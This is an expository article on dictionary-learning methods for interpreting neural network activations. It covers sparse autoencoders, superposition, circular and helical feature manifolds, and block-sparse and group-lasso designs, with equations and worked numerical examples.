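# Dictionary learning designs that recover subspaces and manifolds

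## What is a feature dictionary, and when is one direction per feature too few?

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch it processes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, this list has 4,096 entries. Researchers want to tell from an activation which features of the input the network has detected, such as that the text is in French or that the word names a color. Individual entries rarely show this, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A feature dictionary is a learned set of units that replaces the entries. Ideally, each unit has one meaning, and a few units added together rebuild any given activation.

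Such a dictionary usually holds far more units than the activation has entries, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this effect, called superposition, in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Storing features along almost perpendicular directions causes some interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. Interference does little harm when features are rare, since rare features seldom occur together. In one demonstration, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as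 two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Undoing superposition is a case of sparse coding. Given many activations $x$, the task is to find directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ (the atoms) and, for each activation, coefficients $z_1, \dots, z_m$ (the code) such that

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \quad \text{with only a few } z_j \neq 0.$$

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of atoms give the same $x$. Requiring all but a few coefficients to be zero singles out one combination.

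### The standard sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the atoms and computes the code in a single pass. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

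The encoder compares the activation with one learned pattern per latent, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is that latent's atom, and adds up the results. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left term measures reconstruction error. The right term is the sum of the latents' sizes, and it pushes most of them to zero. It also shrinks latents that should stay large, which is one reason Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents for a $k$ chosen in advance, and sets the others to zero. They used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

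Both kinds of rule are still in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses TopK SAEs for the Qwen and Llama models, and for Gemma it uses SAEs that set a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. These dictionaries have roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, with hundreds active at a time.

Each latent in a standard SAE has a single direction and a value that is never negative, so it can represent only how strongly a feature is present.

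### The weekday circle

That restriction follows from the linear representation hypothesis, a view of how networks store features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They accept the second claim but dispute the first.

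Their main example is the day of the week. A single direction could only rank the days, which would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. They found the seven days arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the twelve months around another. Locating a day takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle, and neither means much alone.

Not every pair of coordinates makes a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. A full circle is not reducible in either way, since its cosine always constrains its sine.

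They also checked whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. They then replaced the circular coordinates at the day's token with those of another day, and the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

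Newer work weakens the evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lands slightly toward Sunday, and took this as a sign of continuity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, with nothing meaningful between them.

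This leaves the two-dimensional arrangement intact, and Gupta and colleagues do not dispute it. But if there are only seven states, seven ordinary atoms lose little apart from the order of the days, so a larger unit matters less for this feature. The case for larger units depends more on features that do vary continuously, such as color, and Gupta and colleagues left those for later work.

### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

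The circle and similar shapes are manifolds, meaning they are smooth and look like flat space up close. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it.

| Shape | A point on it | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | $t$ | 1 | 1 |
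| Circle | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, c\,\theta)$ | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | $(\sin\phi\cos\theta, \sin\phi\sin\theta, \cos\phi)$ | 2 | 3 |

A feature's span dimension can be much larger than its intrinsic dimension. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, a curve that combines linear motion with circular motions of several periods. Each added period increases the span by two dimensions, but the curve's intrinsic dimension remains 1. A decoder that adds up straight directions needs enough of them to cover the whole span. This is why Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, treat low span dimension as a separate and stronger assumption than low intrinsic dimension.

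The weekday points in GPT-2 also vary in intensity, and the circle widens as intensity grows. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, which has intrinsic dimension 2 and span dimension 3.

The word "manifold" implies more than anyone has measured. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In Llama-3.1-8B, they varied one concept at a time, mostly in fixed sentence templates, and found that temperatures and ages formed lines, years a helix, and colors a bowl-shaped surface. These results show that curved features exist, but give little evidence about what share of a model's features are curved. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of SAE atoms in GPT-2 without choosing concepts beforehand, and were puzzled to find so few interpretable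 ones.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues combine superposition with curved features in a model they call the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll M.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_M$ are all the manifolds available to the network, and $S$ is the small set active on the current input. Each active manifold contributes one point. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the sum would include a point on the temperature curve and a point on the weekday circle, plus a point from each of the other active manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the model behind the standard SAE. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of all the manifolds' spans add up to more than the dimension of the activation.

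Both Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues present this model as a hypothesis, and the former explicitly do not claim that real networks satisfy it. The model makes the problem precise. A dictionary has to recover both which manifolds are active and where on each one the activation lies. Fel and colleagues argue that only the first of these calls for sparsity. For a position on a circle, for example, there is no reason to expect either coordinate to be zero.

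A standard SAE applies sparsity to both. Since its latents are never negative, it needs at least three atoms to reach every point of a circle, and most points then require two active latents at once, which the sparsity rule discourages. The SAE can avoid this by spacing many atoms around the circle, each firing on its own short arc, though in practice the arcs overlap and vary in width. This is called fragmentation, and it takes more atoms the more accurate the reconstruction must be. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports that 12 SAE latents were dominant in representing the months in Mistral-7B, compared with 2 units in a dictionary with larger units. A fragmented SAE can still reconstruct the activation well, but none of its latents represents "month" as a whole.

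Four families of designs try to avoid this:

- Block dictionaries switch small groups of atoms on or off as a whole and leave the coordinates inside an active group free, so that one unit covers a subspace.
- Local flat models cover a curved region with many low-dimensional linear patches, each with its own center.
- Curved-coordinate models let a latent be a position on a surface, such as an angle, which a nonlinear decoder turns into an activation.
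- Transformation models learn continuous operations, such as a rotation, and record how far each one has moved a starting pattern.

### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

The most common score is explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations by summing points from known manifolds, then measured how well the best-matching unit reconstructed each manifold's contribution. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, their three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The SAE's score reflects how widely it spread each manifold over its latents, and does not mean that the code as a whole lost half of the information.

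A reconstruction can also be close in distance and still lose something the network depends on. So researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the network run on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) expresses the damage as loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{recon}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

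$L_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{recon}}$ is its loss with reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

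Both scores should be reported with the number of active latents, usually written $L_0$, because any dictionary reconstructs better if it may use more of them. Reconstruction and $L_0$ together are still not enough to judge a dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out, as do Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, that an SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own atom, reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, and explain nothing. Such a dictionary would be as fragmented as possible, yet it would rank first on both measures. Comparing designs with larger units therefore requires additional measures and a decision on whether an active block counts as one latent or several.

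One such measure is absorption, which tests whether latents fire wherever their apparent meaning applies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", fired instead, and its atom contained a piece of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that piece, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. Sparsity explains why this happens. Every "short" starts with S, so one latent can represent both features where two would otherwise fire. In ordinary feature splitting, by contrast, a latent for the letter L splits into one for capitals and one for lowercase, and both remain easy to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

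Low absorption is a good sign, but it doesn't by itself show that a dictionary design recovers manifolds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) left absorption out of an audit of quality metrics because it diagnoses one specific failure. Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy dataset of four features, all single directions, where one feature occurred only when another did. A hierarchy among features is therefore enough to cause absorption, even when none of them is a circle or helix.

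## Where did multidimensional dictionary units come from?

Units that span a subspace are older than sparse autoencoders. Vision researchers were using them by the 1980s to explain how cells in the brain respond to patterns. Statisticians later developed a similar construction to select variables in groups. Fel and colleagues trace their block dictionaries to both lines of work.

### The energy model

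Some cells in the visual cortex, called simple cells, behave roughly like linear filters. They multiply the brightness at each point of a small region by a positive or negative weight and add up the results. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, pointed out that such a filter makes a poor motion detector. When stripes drift across it, the bright stripes alternately line up with the positive and negative weights, so the output rises and falls even though the motion is constant. The output at any instant depends on the phase of the pattern, meaning the position of the stripes relative to the filter.

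Their solution was to use two filters that respond to the same pattern but sit a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes of contrast $A$ and phase $\varphi$, the ideal outputs are $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$. Squaring and adding them gives

$$E = (A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2.$$

This quantity, the energy, does not depend on phase, so it stays constant while the stripes drift and is the same for a moving light-dark edge as for a dark-light one. Adelson and Bergen noted that many complex cells, another type of cell in the visual cortex, behave this way.

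In dictionary terms, the two filters form a block of size two. Their outputs define a point in a plane, the energy is the square of the block norm, and the phase is the angle. The energy model keeps the norm and discards the angle. A small norm can mean either that the pattern is faint or that it lies outside the range the filters respond to. Adelson and Bergen therefore proposed estimating velocity from the ratios between the outputs of several such detectors, because these ratios do not change with contrast.

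### Independent subspace analysis

Adelson and Bergen designed their filters by hand, but Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) showed in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* that a model can learn similar groups from photographs. They started from independent component analysis (ICA), which finds linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. On natural images, ICA finds oriented filters resembling simple cells. Their model, independent subspace analysis, sorts the filters into groups and requires independence only between groups. Within a group, the probability of a set of outputs depends only on its norm.

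For image patches $x_1, \dots, x_T$, filters $w_i$ and groups $S_j$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \log p\Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} (w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big) + T \log |\det W|.$$

The innermost sum is the energy of one group on one patch, and $p$ gives the probability density of the group's outputs as a function of that energy. The rows of $W$ are the filters, and the last term keeps them from shrinking to zero. Hyvärinen and Hoyer rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, and kept the filters perpendicular and of unit length, which makes the last term constant. For $p$ they chose a density with a sharp peak at zero, $\log p(u) = -\alpha\sqrt{u} + \beta$. Maximizing the likelihood then amounts to minimizing

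$$\sum_{t} \sum_{j} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_j} (w_i^\top x_t)^2},$$

the sum of the group norms. With one filter per group, this becomes a sum of absolute values, the same form as the penalty in a standard SAE.

Suppose two filters give outputs of 3 and 4 on the same patch. In separate groups they would add $3 + 4 = 7$ to the objective's sum, but in a shared group they add only $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Sharing a group does not reduce the sum if the filters respond to different patches. The likelihood is therefore higher when filters that tend to respond together, whatever the signs of their outputs, are in the same group.

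The experiment used patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reduced from 256 dimensions to 160, and 40 groups of four filters each. Although nothing in the model refers to orientation or phase, the four filters in a learned group had similar orientations, frequencies and positions, and differed mainly in phase. The norm of a group changed little when a test pattern shifted slightly, but it fell when the pattern's orientation or frequency changed. Image statistics were thus enough to produce the arrangement that Adelson and Bergen had built by hand, although Hyvärinen and Hoyer still had to choose the group size.

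A variant removes the sharp boundaries between groups. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) arranges filters on a map so that those whose outputs remain dependent are close together. *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics* (Hoyer and Hyvärinen, 2000) explains that every neighborhood on the map acts as one subspace, so the subspaces overlap.

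All of these vision models were designed for invariance. Hyvärinen and Hoyer took the norm of a group as the value of its feature and treated the position inside the subspace as a nuisance to remove. Fel and colleagues also use the norm, to measure how strongly a concept is present, but they keep the position because it indicates which variant of the concept is present. Rotating the axes inside a block leaves its subspace unchanged, so no single coordinate has a fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to a block's contributions across many inputs and read positions along the axes of greatest variation. For image models, they color each patch by using its first three coordinates as red, green and blue values.

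This change of purpose limits what current work can take from the older results. A group of filters can have a perfectly invariant norm even if the positions inside it follow no pattern a person could interpret. Such a group would be good enough for a model of complex cells but not for a dictionary meant to recover manifolds.

### The group lasso

The statistical line of work began with regression, where one explanatory factor often takes up several columns of data. Blood type, for example, has four values and needs three columns of zeros and ones. The lasso, a popular method for selecting variables, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and selects columns individually. In *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, Yuan and Lin (2006) found that the lasso often keeps more factors than necessary and that its selection can change when a researcher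 recodes a factor in an equivalent way.

The group lasso instead minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|Y - \sum_{j} X_j \beta_j\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \sqrt{p_j}\, \|\beta_j\|_2.$$

Here $Y$ is the quantity to predict, $X_j$ holds the $p_j$ columns of factor $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the vector of their coefficients. The weight $\sqrt{p_j}$ adjusts for group size. Yuan and Lin credit the penalty to Bakin's 1999 work. Because the norms are not squared, the penalty has a sharp corner where a whole group equals zero, so many groups end up exactly at zero. Within a nonzero group, the penalty depends only on the length of $\beta_j$, so it doesn't push individual coefficients to zero.

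Yuan and Lin solve the problem one group at a time, holding the others fixed. They assume that the columns of $X_j$ are perpendicular and of unit length. Let $s$ be the coefficients that group $j$ would receive with no penalty, and write $\theta = \lambda\sqrt{p_j}$. The task is then to minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}\|s - \beta\|_2^2 + \theta\|\beta\|_2$. If the solution is nonzero, the gradient vanishes there:

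$$\beta - s + \theta\frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|_2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \Big(1 + \frac{\theta}{\|\beta\|_2}\Big)\beta = s.$$

The factor in parentheses is a positive number, so $\beta$ points in the same direction as $s$. Comparing lengths gives $\|\beta\|_2 = \|s\|_2 - \theta$, which is possible only if $s$ is longer than $\theta$. Otherwise the solution is zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

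$$\beta = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|s\|_2},\, 0\Big)\, s.$$

This step, called block shrinkage or block soft-thresholding, shortens a vector without changing its direction. For example, the code $(0.87, 0.50)$ has length 1 and lies at 30 degrees. Block shrinkage by 0.2 multiplies both coordinates by 0.8 and gives about $(0.69, 0.40)$, still at 30 degrees. The lasso would instead subtract 0.2 from each coordinate, giving about $(0.67, 0.30)$, which lies at 24 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the lasso sets the second coordinate to zero, which changes the angle to 0 degrees, while block shrinkage keeps it at 30.

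If the code describes a position on a circle, coordinate shrinkage gives the wrong position. An error of six degrees would hardly matter for the weekdays, which lie much farther apart, but it would matter for a feature that varies continuously. The error also depends on where the axes lie, since a point at 45 degrees would not rotate at all. Block shrinkage gives the same result for any choice of perpendicular axes within the block. It still shortens the code, so it underestimates how strongly a feature is present, much as the penalty in a standard SAE does.

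### Known blocks and unknown subspaces

Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, studied the same structure in signal processing. They wanted to recover a long coefficient vector $x$ from a shorter vector $y = Dx$, where $D$ is a known dictionary. They divided $x$ into blocks of length $d$ and called it block $k$-sparse if at most $k$ blocks are nonzero. One of their two methods minimizes the sum of the block norms subject to $y = Dx$.

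The other, block orthogonal matching pursuit, chooses blocks one at a time:

1. Find the block whose subspace best matches the part of $y$ not yet explained.
2. Refit the coefficients of all blocks chosen so far by least squares.
3. Subtract the result from $y$ and repeat.

If the subspaces overlap little enough, both methods recover the correct coefficients, and the pursuit needs at most $k$ steps. The signals are sums of points from several subspaces, which is the additive mixture of manifolds with each manifold confined to a flat subspace. But both methods need the dictionary in advance, and researchers don't have one for a neural network.

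Elhamifar and Vidal started without one. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012), the data might be photographs of several people's faces under changing light. Photographs of one person lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and the task is to sort the images by person without knowing any of the subspaces. The method uses the data as its own dictionary. It writes each point $y_i$ as a sparse combination of the other points by solving

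$$\min_{c_i} \|c_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i = Y c_i, \quad c_{ii} = 0,$$

where the columns of $Y$ are all the data points and the last condition stops a point from representing itself. A point in a three-dimensional subspace needs only about three others from that subspace, so the sparse solution tends to select points of the same kind. The method then links every point to those it selected and divides the resulting network into tightly connected clusters.

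This works only if each point lies in a single subspace. Suppose weekdays occupy one plane of a four-dimensional space and months occupy another, perpendicular to it. An activation for "a Tuesday in March" has a nonzero part in each plane, so it lies in neither. Assigning it to one plane loses the information in the other. The only subspace that contains all such activations is the whole four-dimensional space, which doesn't separate weekdays from months.

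Clustering could treat every combination of features as its own subspace, but there are too many combinations. With 500 planes and three active at a time, there are about 20.7 million, each spanning up to six dimensions. The method needs more points in each subspace than the subspace has dimensions, so it would require well over 100 million activations spread evenly across them. Data from "Tuesday in April" also wouldn't help it fit "Tuesday in March". A dictionary that represents each activation as a sum of blocks needs to learn only the 500 planes.

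Subspaces in superposition also fall outside Elhamifar and Vidal's strongest guarantee because their dimensions, by definition, add up to more than the dimension of the space they jointly span. A weaker guarantee covers subspaces that meet only at the origin, if the angles between them are large enough for the way the data are distributed.

### Early group-sparse autoencoders

Learning the dictionary while still allowing sums was the aim of Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*. Their encoder and decoder share one matrix $A$:

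$$z = \sigma_\lambda(A^\top x), \qquad \hat{x} = A z.$$

The function $\sigma_\lambda$, which Theodosis and colleagues informally call "Group ReLU", is the block shrinkage step of the group lasso. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, because the shrinkage already sets weak groups to zero.

They proved that gradient descent brings $A$ close to the dictionary that generated the data, though not exactly to it. The proof assumes that training starts near the true dictionary, that few groups are active at once and that different groups overlap little. It also assumes that the norm of each active group lies within fixed bounds, whereas comparable proofs for ordinary sparse autoencoders bound the individual coefficients. The looser condition suits a circle, where one coordinate can pass through zero while the norm stays the same.

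In simulations, they generated 10,000 points in 950 dimensions from 500 groups of two atoms, with three groups active in each point and added noise. The group-sparse autoencoder came closer to the true dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It also identified the active groups correctly, while the ordinary one failed to find the active atoms. However, the test was fairly easy, because a dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 950 dimensions involves hardly any superposition and training began from a heavily distorted copy of the true dictionary. The copy's atoms had an average correlation of about 0.15 with the true ones, whereas random directions in 950 dimensions would typically correlate at only about 0.03.

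Theodosis and colleagues also trained on 60,000 images from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, using ten groups of 16 atoms. The baseline was a sparse autoencoder with 160 separate atoms. Its atoms looked like pen strokes, while those of the group-sparse autoencoder looked like whole digits. They then sorted 10,000 test images into ten clusters with two standard algorithms and measured how often the clusters matched the digits:

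| Input to the clustering | k-means | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 54.5% | 63.0% |
| Sparse codes | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Group-sparse codes | 74.5% | 79.4% |

The improvement is large, but clustering is an easier task than recovering a network's features. Theodosis and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of digits and treat images that activate the same group as members of one class. Since each image shows a single digit, the experiment doesn't test whether the autoencoder can separate several features that occur together. It also doesn't test whether the 16 coordinates inside a group describe anything recognizable, such as slant or thickness.

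## How does a sparse autoencoder with subspace latents work?

Current designs have the same three parts as Theodosis and colleagues' group-sparse autoencoder, which are a linear encoder, a rule that switches whole blocks on or off, and a linear decoder. They use different rules, and most let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. Fel and colleagues built three such designs for image models, called block-sparse featurizers. Dalili and Mahdavi built a fourth for language models, called the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA).

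### One forward pass

Suppose an image model's activations have four entries, and a dictionary has three blocks of two atoms each. One block represents hue, which is circular, another represents brightness, which lies along a line, and the third represents a texture.

| Block | First atom | Second atom |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Brightness | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
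| Texture | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) |

The two atoms in each block have unit length and are perpendicular to each other. The texture block overlaps the other two because six atoms cannot all be perpendicular to one another in four dimensions.

Now take an image patch with a hue at 120 degrees and strength 2, a brightness of 1.5, and no texture. Its activation is $x = (-1.00, 1.73, 1.50, 0)$. With at most two active blocks ($k = 2$), the forward pass goes as follows:

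1. Encode. The dot product of $x$ with each atom gives six numbers: −1.00, 1.73, 1.50, 0, −0.60 and −0.16.
2. Partition. These form three pairs, $(-1.00, 1.73)$ for hue, $(1.50, 0)$ for brightness and $(-0.60, -0.16)$ for texture.
3. Take norms. The pairs have lengths 2.00, 1.50 and 0.62.
4. Select. The two longest pairs stay as they are, and both texture coordinates become zero.
5. Decode. Each remaining coordinate multiplies its atom, and the sum is $(-1.00, 1.73, 1.50, 0)$, the original activation.

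Brightness uses only one of the two dimensions in its block, while hue uses both. If the hue moves to 150 degrees, its code changes to $(-1.73, 1.00)$, but the code's norm stays at 2.00. Because the selection rule depends only on the norm, changing the hue doesn't make its own block more or less likely to stay active.

It can affect other blocks, though. At a hue of 180 degrees, the activation is $(-2, 0, 1.5, 0)$ and the norm of the texture block rises to 1.70, more than the brightness block's 1.50. The rule then keeps hue and texture, drops brightness, and reconstructs $(-2.72, -0.72, 0.96, -0.96)$, which is far from the activation. Block orthogonal matching pursuit would avoid this mistake by subtracting the hue first. That would leave $(0, 0, 1.5, 0)$, where the brightness block has norm 1.50 and the texture block only 1.20. A block-sparse featurizer is faster because it computes all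 norms at once, but it never makes that subtraction.

Finding the best set of $k$ blocks is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Some approximation is therefore unavoidable. Dalili and Mahdavi leave open the question of when a learned encoder with this selection rule finds the right blocks in a sum of several features.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested a different rule, Tournament Top-K, meant to stop two blocks from sharing one feature. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. In the example, the rule could recover brightness at 180 degrees, but it would also exclude texture from patches where a stronger hue is present.

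### Three block-sparse featurizers

$D_g$ is the matrix whose columns are the $b$ atoms of block $g$, and $z_g$ is that block's code. All three designs of Fel and colleagues reconstruct the activation as $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$. The operator $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.

The vanilla featurizer learns its encoder $W$ separately from its decoder:

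$$z = \Pi_k(Wx + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \|D_g\|_F \le 1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

A separate encoder can learn filters that differ from the atoms, which may reduce interference between blocks but can't always remove it. In the example, hue and brightness together fill all four dimensions, so a linear filter that ignored both would have to be zero and could not detect texture.

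The constraint limits the overall size of a block's atoms, measured by $\|D_g\|_F$, the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Without this limit, training could double a block's atoms and halve its code. The reconstruction would be the same, but the code's norm would be half as large, so $\Pi_k$ would select the block less often.

The Grassmannian featurizer uses the atoms themselves as the encoder:

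$$z = \Pi_k(\gamma D^\top x), \qquad D_g^\top D_g = I, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

The second condition makes the atoms in a block perpendicular and of unit length, as in the worked example. The name comes from the Grassmannian, the space in which each point is a subspace of a given dimension. Fel and colleagues add the positive scale $\gamma$, shared by all blocks, to compensate for energy lost by tying the encoder to the decoder. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave $\gamma$ out, so their version learns only the atoms.

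When a block's atoms are perpendicular and equal in length, the norm of its code is proportional to the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. This may not hold in a vanilla block. Suppose its two atoms are perpendicular but one is half as long as the other. To reconstruct a circle, the code then has to trace an ellipse, with a norm twice as large at some positions as at others. The selection rule would favor certain hues for reasons unrelated to the image.

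The group lasso featurizer has a separate encoder like the vanilla one, but replaces $\Pi_k$ with block shrinkage. With $u = Wx + b_{\text{enc}}$, its code and loss are

$$z_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\|u_g\|_2},\, 0\Big)\, u_g, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|z_g\|_2.$$

Each block learns its own threshold $\theta_g$, and the number of active blocks can vary between inputs. In the example with a hue of 120 degrees, setting all thresholds to 0.7 would shrink the hue code to $(-0.65, 1.13)$ without changing its angle. The brightness norm would fall from 1.50 to 0.80, and the texture block would switch off. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while more blocks are active than a chosen target. They found this easier to control than adjusting $\lambda$ alone, but regard it as a practical fix that needs a more principled replacement.

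All three designs also train with an auxiliary loss, in which the blocks that just missed selection try to reconstruct the remaining error.

### SASA and the rank of a block

SASA selects blocks by norm, as the vanilla featurizer does. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks of six atoms with 20 blocks active per token, or 120 active coordinates. For Mistral-7B, they used 4,096 blocks of eight atoms and a target of ten active blocks. The Mistral-7B version ranks blocks across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses a fixed norm threshold afterwards, so some tokens can have more active blocks than others.

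The main addition is a penalty that addresses a mismatch in size. All blocks have the same width, but features have different span dimensions. If $E_g$ is the part of the encoder that belongs to block $g$, an active block contributes $D_g E_g x$ to the reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi call the matrix $D_g E_g$ the block's reconstruction map and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{dim}} \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*.$$

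The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its input along certain perpendicular directions. The matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Penalizing the nuclear norm lowers the rank by driving small singular values to zero, much as the penalty on latents in a standard SAE drives small latents to zero.

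A simplified case shows which directions survive. Suppose one block handles every input, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean square of the inputs along direction $j$. If the block multiplies that direction by $w_j$, the direction adds

$$\sigma_j^2 (1 - w_j)^2 + \lambda_{\text{dim}} w_j$$

to the average loss. The best choice is

$$w_j = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{dim}}}{2\sigma_j^2},\, 0\Big).$$

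The block therefore drops any direction in which the mean square is at most $\lambda_{\text{dim}}/2$. A circle of radius 2 with evenly spread points has a mean square of 2 along each of its two axes. With $\lambda_{\text{dim}} = 0.2$, the block keeps both axes and multiplies them by 0.95. It drops a third direction that contains only noise with a mean square of 0.05. A block with room for six dimensions would then use two, and would make the circle 5% too small.

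The penalty applies to the map because the atoms alone don't determine what a block does. Many pairs of encoder and decoder give the same map, and

$$\|W_g\|_* = \min_{D_g E_g = W_g} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|D_g\|_F^2 + \|E_g\|_F^2\big).$$

The nuclear norm is thus the smallest weight-decay cost (half the sum of squared weights) of any pair that produces the map $W_g$.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on artificial data with features of one to eight dimensions and blocks of width ten. They defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty removes more dimensions where fewer are needed, as intended. But blocks for one-dimensional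 features still used about four dimensions, so a trained block's rank is a poor estimate of its feature's dimension.

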